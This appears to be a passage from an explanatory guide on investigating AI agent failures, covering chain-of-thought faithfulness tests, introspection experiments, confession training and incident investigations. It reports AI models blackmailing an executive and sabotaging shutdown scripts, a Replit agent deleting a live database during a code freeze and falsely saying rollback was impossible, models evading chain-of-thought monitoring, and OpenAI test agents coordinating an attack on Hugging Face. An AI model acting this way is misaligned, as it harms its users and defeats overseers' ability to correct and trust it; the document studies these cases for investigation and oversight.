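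Their distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is useful. The refund agent's sentence about the policy may be accurate even though it omits the cut-off list. But an investigator needs to know which factors changed the behaviour, so leaving out the decisive one is a serious problem even if every sentence is true. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues for caution for this reason. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

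### Removing a sentence and sampling again

The hint test doesn't show whether the written reasoning itself affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using four tests that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises:

- Early answering: make the model answer without the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
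- Added mistakes: insert an error and see whether it changes the answer.
- Paraphrase: reword the reasoning. If only the meaning matters, the answer should stay the same.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the content.

The results varied considerably by task. Early answering can also miss the influence of earlier sentences. If a model reliably writes a crucial calculation near the end of its reasoning, an answer forced before that point will usually be wrong, so the earlier sentence that led to the calculation will seem to have had no effect.

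In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead. For each sentence Sᵢ, they generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. The new sentence often has the same meaning, so they keep only the continuations in which it is sufficiently different. They then compare the final answers:

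importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

A is the answer with the original sentence, A′ is the answer with a different one, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D[p ‖ q] = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The importance is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the refund agent refunds the lamp in 90% of continuations with the policy sentence and in 60% without it. The importance is then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. The measure is never negative, so the investigator also has to compare the percentages to see whether the sentence made the refund more or less likely.

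This is closely related to replaying an action, except that, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, there is no environment to restore.

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 solutions by one 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Early answering had made calculations look most important, but with resampling the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model went back to reconsider a step. Many calculations follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan. The sample is small, though, and agents mostly do work other than mathematics.

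### Stated motives in a blackmail scenario

After researchers delete a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look less important than it was. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling whenever the idea returns. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to get rid of its idea, and they calculate its importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

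They applied this to a scenario from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". A model acting as a company's e-mail assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their reasoning sometimes includes sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appear to state the motive for the threat.

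For each of four open-weight models, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. The self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four interventions, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two about equally likely outcomes, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the probability of each. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as one proposing an e-mail to the executive about his affair, mattered more.

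Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably more rationalisations than causes. Their experiment supports this conclusion about the statements, but it is much weaker evidence about whether self-preservation motivated the model. The e-mails announcing the shutdown were still in the prompt after the statements were gone, and they could have influenced the model without any mention of survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal what happens inside the model and that they don't have definitive evidence about self-preservation. To test the motive, researchers would have to change the threat of shutdown.

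The result for the planning sentences is also limited. A model that doesn't write a plan for blackmail in a given run is unlikely to carry one out, but that doesn't explain why it made the plan in other runs.

A sentence can also predict the outcome almost perfectly while having almost no effect on it. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", its decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A judge looking for the sentence that caused the decision could easily choose this one by mistake.

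### Handwritten edits

An investigator might test a sentence more simply by writing a replacement. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or other runs. For the rest, they sampled many next sentences from the model and picked one with the required meaning.

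Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences the model had produced in context had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The models often ignored or quickly reversed the handwritten sentences, which tended to fit badly with the text before them. So if an investigator inserts a sentence of doubt and the agent carries on as before, the same doubt might still have changed the agent's behaviour if the agent had produced it in its own words.

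The sampled sentences may differ in more than the intended meaning. For example, a sentence that expresses doubt may also suggest a different plan, and then the experiment measures the effect of both.

### Influence without a mention

A hint can affect a model's reasoning even when the model never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each question they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of each one into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer excerpts.

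The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step, and each choice makes the hinted answer a little more likely.

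Some of this increase would appear even if the hint had no effect on the text, since any reasoning that ends in answer B will tend to lead another copy of the model to B. A better control would use reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint. The model's wording is more direct evidence. The model used "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, 30% less often when there was a hint.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the job-application experiment. Models almost never mention an applicant's ethnicity or gender as a reason for their decision. Yet the model wrote different things about identical résumés depending on whether the name was typical of Black women or white men. In a statistical analysis, those differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. An investigator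 who checks each sentence for dishonesty might find nothing wrong, because the bias becomes visible only by comparing many runs with different names.

### Rewording the instructions to test a motive

Investigators can use the reasoning to form a hypothesis and then test it by changing the situation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) did this for shutdown resistance. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, an agent worked through a series of mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script. The sabotage could be a sign of self-preservation.

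Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it. The user tells the agent to keep requesting problems until it receives the message "Done" and then submit all its answers. When the agent makes its third request, it learns that the next one will trigger the shutdown. If it complies, it can't submit anything.

The agent's reasoning led Rajamanoharan and Nanda to suspect that it had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority, and that it wasn't trying to survive. When the instructions warned the agent to accept a shutdown, every run that failed to comply contained a statement about finishing the task or saving its progress. The agent also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which a judge found in 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions and 89% of the much smaller number with the warning.

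They tested this by changing the instructions and, separately, by removing the conflict. Each row in the table covers 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the agent was told | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
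| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which the agent immediately requested the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the agent didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. They also found full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs per condition, when the instructions were clear or the task was already finished.

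In the last row of the table, the agent had the original instructions but never resisted shutdown, because it had already submitted its answers and shutdown no longer conflicted with the task. If it had wanted to avoid shutdown for its own sake, it should still have resisted sometimes, so the result fits the explanation that it resisted in order to finish the task. A drop in resistance under clearer instructions is weaker evidence for this explanation, since a clearer instruction might just outweigh a desire to survive.

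The change from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret. The new wording set the priority, but it also added an instruction to keep requesting problems, because some runs had stopped without requesting any. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A result of 1,000 out of 1,000 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that the agent may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but give more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, the experiment shows that instructions can override that reasoning, but the underlying danger remains. One of the researchers replied that a model that resists shutdown only to complete its assigned task is different from one with a lasting goal of its own. The two partly disagree about what counts as self-preservation, and the data fit both positions. Another commenter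 pointed out that in Anthropic's blackmail study, most models still resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, with no conflict over goals. The explanation for this environment therefore may not hold in others.

Palisade also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance, but *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that they didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and also found that wording mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that their environment is too sensitive to wording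 to reveal a mild preference for survival, and they don't claim to have ruled one out.

### Tasks that require written steps

METR argues that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very informative. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it out. If a task needs the scratchpad, at least some of the work should appear there.

To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten previous attempts, and included clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, so guessing was impractical. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a string and adding 4,002. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue without writing anything, and classed the clue as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

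METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. Across 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. Those three may be errors in METR's classification.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it showed every major step, even if the model lied about where the numbers came from. In one illustration, the model claims to have seen a calculation in a dream and then carries it out correctly. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, models often failed to do so, even with difficult clues. The reasoning is therefore better evidence of what the model worked out than of where it got the information.

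METR also gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and had it guess whether the model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that the models could decode without writing out the steps, because reasoning that jumps to the right answer looks different from a real solution. But the two groups of runs had different prompts, and the runs without clues used easier problems, so o3 may have picked up on differences that wouldn't exist in practice. Even with the same accuracy, about four in five alarms would be false if only 1% of real runs involved the behaviour.

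The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. Expert testers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning, with little success on the difficult clues. But they could only change the prompts, and METR warns that training might teach a model to hide its reasoning more effectively.

A newer study, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they constrain what the model writes next, and also concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. This suggests that investigators should consider whether the agent could have done the same thing without writing out its reasoning. METR expects reasoning to be a poor guide to simple behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear or taking an applicant's gender into account, but a much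 better one when an agent has to plan a complicated series of actions. For example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have been a major obstacle to investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

Findings from 2025 may be too optimistic for newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

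### Explicit plans and silence

If an agent writes that it will rename the shutdown script so that the script can't run, and the action log shows that it then did so, this is strong evidence that the agent planned the action. The agent wrote the plan first, the plan was specific enough that a chance match is unlikely, and the harness recorded the action independently. The agent's reason for making the plan is less certain. If it also wrote that it had to survive, that would be a hypothesis to test, as the blackmail and shutdown experiments show.

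Silence about a factor is much weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that the factor affected the behaviour, as judged before reading the reasoning, and d the probability that the model would mention it if it did. If the model never mentions factors that had no effect, then

P(factor mattered | no mention) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disclosure rate of 25%, silence lowers the probability only to 43%. With a rate of 2%, as in the reward-hacking experiments, the probability stays above 49%. With the 89.9% rate of the best model in Young's study, it falls to 9%. Silence can therefore be informative only if the investigator has good reason to think that this model would have mentioned this factor. That reason is strongest when the agent could have used the factor only by working through it in writing.

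The refund agent wrote "I can refund this one" and then refunded the lamp, so it probably didn't choose the kettle and enter the wrong order number by mistake. Its reasoning doesn't mention that the order list was incomplete. But the agent could act on an incomplete list without writing about it, so this omission is only very weak evidence that the list wasn't a cause.

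## Explanations given after the failure

The refund agent wrote "I misread the policy" a day after it acted, when an employee asked what had gone wrong. An explanation like this is usually the easiest record to get and often the first one people quote.

### How a model writes its explanation

When the employee asks the question, the harness adds it to the end of the transcript and sends the whole text to the model, which writes a plausible continuation. The model has no memory of the run beyond what it can infer from that text. It could write "I misread the policy" using only the policy line, the refund and a question that implies a mistake, and so could anyone else who read the transcript.

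But the model may have more information than the text alone. As it reads, it computes many numbers at each word, called activations, which can carry information it never writes down. In the usual design, the activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word, so adding a question at the end doesn't change the earlier activations. If the same model receives exactly the same text, it recomputes the activations it had when it sent the refund, apart from small numerical differences. It could use them in its answer, but it may not.

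| Who explains the failure | What it reads | Which activations it can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, continuing the conversation | The original context and the question | Those it had when it acted, recomputed |
| A fresh copy of the model, with the transcript pasted into a new conversation | The same words, presented as a document | Those of a reader of the document, which may be similar but aren't the same |
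| A different model | The same words | Its own, as a reader |

An agent that seems to be continuing the conversation may have lost this advantage. Some harnesses delete earlier reasoning or replace a long transcript with a summary, and the provider may have updated the model since the failure.

An investigator can test whether an agent's explanations draw on anything beyond the transcript by giving the same transcript and question to a different model. The test requires failures with known causes, from planted faults or replays. If the agent names the right cause in 60 of 100 failures and the other model does so in 59, the agent's explanations are useful, but there is no sign that they draw on anything beyond the transcript. If the agent had got 75 right, it might have used such extra information, or it might just be better at analysing failures. To separate these possibilities, the investigator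 should also have each model explain the other's failures. A model that uses information beyond the transcript would do better on its own runs than its general skill predicts.

### The parallel with people

Psychologists have used a similar control on people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they decided. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

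People can also credit a plausible cue with the effect of a less obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier hinted at this by casually setting a cord in motion. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part. In the refund run, the ambiguous policy line may be a similar cue, since it is an obvious explanation whether or not it changed what the agent did.

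The study closest to the two-model control is by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people who hadn't read the application predicted the effects from brief descriptions.

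| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact values don't mean much, but the readers and outsiders agree closely even where both are wrong. If agents explain themselves in the same way, they will be right when a failure has the usual cause for its type, but will tend to be wrong when the cause is something few people would think of, such as an item's position in a list.

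These studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the results don't show that people can never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asks people about the causes of a decision, when introspection should be about the decision process. This may be a valid defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know the causes.

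*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and more direct challenge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Outsiders who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did. Only 40% of participants weighed up all the attributes in the way that earlier studies had assumed everyone did, so those studies probably underestimated people's accuracy.

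The two sets of results are compatible, because people may know fairly well how they weighed their reasons and still miss an influence they wouldn't count as a reason. A home's attributes are visible and are sensible reasons for choosing it, while position in a row is not a sensible reason for a choice.

### A wrong account of mental arithmetic

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the network estimates the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

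Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Another model would probably also describe the school method if it saw only the question and the answer. Checking the explanation against the answer wouldn't expose the error, because carrying the 1 does give 95. Anthropic warns that its method for tracing the model's computation captures only a fraction of it, even on short prompts, so the account of the two paths is also incomplete.

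### Injected concepts

One wrong explanation doesn't show that models have no access to their internal states. To test for access, a researcher needs to know what the internal state is, and the simplest way is to put it there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
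2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the bread pattern to the model's activations while it reads the question and answers. In control trials, add nothing.

An answer counted as a success if the model coherently reported an injected thought and identified it before writing the word for it. The order matters because the injection also makes the model more likely to write that word, in this case "bread". A model that had already written the word for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something was odd.

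Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer of the network and the best injection strength. In 100 control trials, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. With only 100 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a correct report is at least six times as likely after an injection as a false alarm is without one. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the model failed to report most injections.

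The extra detail in a successful report may still be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey says such descriptions may have no basis in the model's internal state.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an investigation of a failure. The researchers ask the model which word a sentence brings to mind, but they write its answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they ask whether it meant to say that, it usually replies that the word was an accident. If they inject the pattern for "bread" while the model reads the sentence, it more often claims that it meant to say "bread". Injecting the pattern for a different word has less effect, and so does injecting the "bread" pattern after the answer.

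The transcript up to that question is identical with and without the injection, so another model reading it couldn't tell the two cases apart. Opus 4.1's answer therefore depended on an internal state that wasn't in the text. But the answer was false, because the model hadn't chosen the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argue that people have private knowledge of what they were attending to or planning but may not know how one thought led to another.

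Studies of self-prediction are less conclusive. Lindsey reviews work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict how a particular model would behave and found that the model predicted itself better than other models did. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no further advantage for a model predicting itself. An investigator should therefore use a comparison model that is as similar to the agent as possible. Lindsey also describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights. The model could report the weights without seeing its choices, much as people did in Morris and colleagues' study. This shows knowledge of a trained tendency rather than of what happened in one run.

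### What training does to these reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection experiment on open-weight models, with 500 concepts. Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3 235B detected a moderate share of injections with no false alarms under several wordings of the question.

The version of Gemma without conversational training, by contrast, claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its claims didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. The researchers also had copies of another model, OLMo, from each stage of training. Its false alarms fell to about zero only when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers, not after training on example answers alone. Two models can therefore sound equally confident about their internal states when only one has any basis for its claims.

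Training can also make a model deny what it could detect. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations that drives refusals, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They traced detection to features in the network that respond to an unusual disturbance and switch off a default "no". When the unmodified model answers "no", it may therefore be giving this default answer more than showing that it has nothing to report.

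All these experiments involve a strong, artificial disturbance. Noticing such a disturbance is much simpler than working out whether an ambiguous policy line or a cut-off order list led to a refund. The results show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but they don't measure how reliable explanations of failures are.

### Confessions

Developers can try to train models to admit what they have done instead of hiding it. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a method it calls confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model first gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task.

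The separation matters because a single score for both could teach the model to hide its shortcuts. Suppose a coding agent passes a test by editing the test file. If admitting this lowered its reward for the task, it would learn not to admit it. With a separate reward, it gains from the admission without losing any of its reward for the task.

*Split Personality Training* reports low false-negative rates for confessions, meaning that the models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. An investigator also needs to know how often a model confesses to something it hasn't done. Suppose a model confesses in 95% of runs with a violation. If it also confesses in 5% of clean runs, a confession is 19 times as likely after a violation as after a clean run. If it confesses in half of clean runs, a confession is only 1.9 times as likely after a violation.

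Admitting an act is also different from knowing its cause. A grader can check "I edited the test file" against the action log and reward the agent for telling the truth, but checking "I edited it because the instructions were contradictory" requires knowing what the agent would have done under clear instructions. Unless someone has run that experiment, the grader can reward the explanation only for being plausible, and training on such rewards would make explanations more plausible without necessarily making them more accurate. In the refund run, a well-trained agent might confess that it sent the money without asking which order the customer meant. That would be true and useful, but the employee would still not know why the agent didn't ask.

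Training models to be honest about acts a grader can check may also make them more honest about other things. *Split Personality Training* also describes a study in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit hidden objectives. A hidden objective is closer to a motive than an edited file is. But those models had been trained to have the objective, whereas an agent that makes an ordinary mistake may have no comparable fact to disclose.

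*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can't change the behaviour it reports on, as it could if the same weights did both jobs. But the reporter isn't quite the same model as the one that acted, so its explanations need the same comparison with an outsider's.

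### The Replit database

An incident from July 2025 shows why investigators should split an agent's account into separate claims. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, when pressed, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", run commands without permission and destroyed all the production data. It also wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state.

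| The agent's claim | What it is about | How to check it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It ran commands without permission and destroyed the data | Its actions | The command log, the instructions and the database | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data |
| A rollback was impossible | The system | Read the documentation or try a rollback | False |
| It "panicked" | Its motive or internal state | No ordinary record can settle it | Unknown |

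The claim about the rollback was the most urgent to check, because Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had believed it. LatestLY reproduces his posts saying that the agent had called a rollback impossible and, later, that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says instead that he recovered the data manually, but he got it back in both accounts. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation, which would have taken a few minutes to check, said a rollback would also reverse database changes.

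Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its false claim or not known about the recovery options. The transcript could help narrow down why the agent made the claim. If it had neither read the documentation nor tried a rollback, it was probably guessing. If it had just read that a rollback would work, guessing is much less likely and deception is more likely.

"Panicked" is harder to use. People often explain rash acts this way, so a model could easily produce the word from the transcript, whatever happened inside the network. Like "I misread the policy", it has to be restated before anyone can test it. If it means that the agent reacted to an alarming tool result, Replit could replay the run without that result.

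The company didn't need to settle this before acting, because blocking an agent's access to the live database prevents it from deleting the database, whatever its reasons. Fortune reports that Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### How much an explanation should count

An investigator can treat an agent's explanation like a witness's testimony and ask how much more likely the agent would be to give it if it were true. Let R be the claim that the agent misread the policy. Bayes' rule gives

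odds of R after the report = odds of R before × P(report | R) / P(report | not R)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent says "I misread the policy" in 80% of the failures where that is true and in 60% of the failures where it isn't. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If the investigator initially put the chance of a misreading at 30%, the explanation raises it only to 36%. Out of 100 failures, the agent would misread the policy in 30 and report a misreading in 24 of those. It would also report one in 42 of the other 70, so only 24 of the 66 reports, or 36%, would be right.

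With these figures, the absence of this explanation would be more informative than its presence, because the agent gives it for most failures. It would be missing in 6 of the 30 failures with a misreading and 28 of the 70 without one, so its absence would lower the probability of a misreading to 18%.

Developers can estimate the ratio for their own agent by planting faults in a test system, confirming by replay which ones cause failures, and asking the agent a fixed question after each failure. The estimate applies only to similar failures and the same wording of the question. Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasons by comparing them with doctors' notes and legal opinions, which are also self-reports but are still the basis for audits. The comparison is reasonable, but an auditor can learn from experience how far to trust a doctor's notes, and for an agent that experience has to come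 from the test failures.

The ratio should measure only what the explanation adds to the transcript. If the agent bases its explanation only on the ambiguous policy line, which the investigator has already taken into account, the explanation adds nothing. The same is true of a judge's label that repeats the transcript.

### Leading questions

The way the employee asks can remove what little information the answer contains. Suppose the question is "Did you misread the policy?", and in a share s of cases the agent simply agrees. In the remaining cases it says yes at its usual rates, 80% if the claim is true and 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then

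(s + (1 − s) × 0.8) / (s + (1 − s) × 0.6)

| Share of cases in which the agent simply agrees | Yes, if true | Yes, if false | Likelihood ratio | A 30% prior becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 33% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 1.02 | 30% |

As s approaches 1, the agent says yes almost every time and the ratio approaches 1, so the investigator gets more confessions, but each is weaker evidence.

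The injection experiments show that wording has effects of this kind. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one version of the question described an injected thought as a strong association or something "on the tip of your tongue". With this version, both models raised more false alarms and detected fewer real injections than with the original wording. When told that injections were rare and asked to be conservative, the models raised no false alarms.

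Vague questions can also produce misleading answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injected concept and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 answers given with a concept injected showed any sign that the model had detected it. A good question defines what counts as a yes without suggesting that yes is the right answer.

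"What went wrong?" is a mildly leading question because it implies that something did. The shop could instead ask "How did you decide which order to refund?", and ask the same question after successful refunds. If the agent describes a misreading only after it learns of a complaint, the complaint probably prompted the explanation.

With an agent, unlike a human witness, investigators can also restart the conversation from just before the first question, so that one question doesn't influence the answer to the next. The employee could ask in separate conversations whether the agent misread the policy, relied on an incomplete order list or entered the wrong order number. An agent that says yes to all three is agreeing with the questioner. Asking the same question 20 times is less useful, since a transcript that leads the agent to a wrong explanation may well do so every time.

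## The Hugging Face investigation of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the outside researchers who investigated could neither question those agents nor run them again. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7 and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 used a message board that agents had improvised on an internal service, and about 700 of these took part in the attack, which ended on July 13. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI apparently used no such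 check.

### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the incident from two sets of records. The first was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of some 6,000 files, along with about 63,000 ordinary messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

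OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Nearly every agent in such a sample will have had something to do with the attack, so, as with a file of failed runs, an investigator can't use it to find out how many agents joined or how they differed from those that didn't. The search is also more likely to find agents that did the visible technical work than those that planned or ran tests for others without naming the target.

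The first selection missed most of the attack. OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and could trace only a quarter of them to agents in the selection. Allowing for matches OpenAI had missed, the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It chose them by searching the ExploitGym runs of July 7 to 13 for the message board's address, so an agent's inclusion no longer depended on whether it had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was a stage of some project. From the larger set, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

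With the larger set, they could also choose a sensible denominator for the share of agents that joined the attack. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board, but some of the 1,200 had stopped before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The second selection still leaves out the large majority of agents, which never encountered the board. It can show what agents did after finding the board, but not why they found it when others didn't.

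### Checking for gaps

To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the source of each one. The analyst found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases. In six others it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart of the agent's container had erased part of it. It couldn't trace the last message.

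The investigators conclude that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in that week and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly too strong for the sample, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%. For the second, the sample is compatible with anything from about 86% to 97%. Both figures are consistent with a separate estimate that restarts erased 3–4% of these agents' activity.

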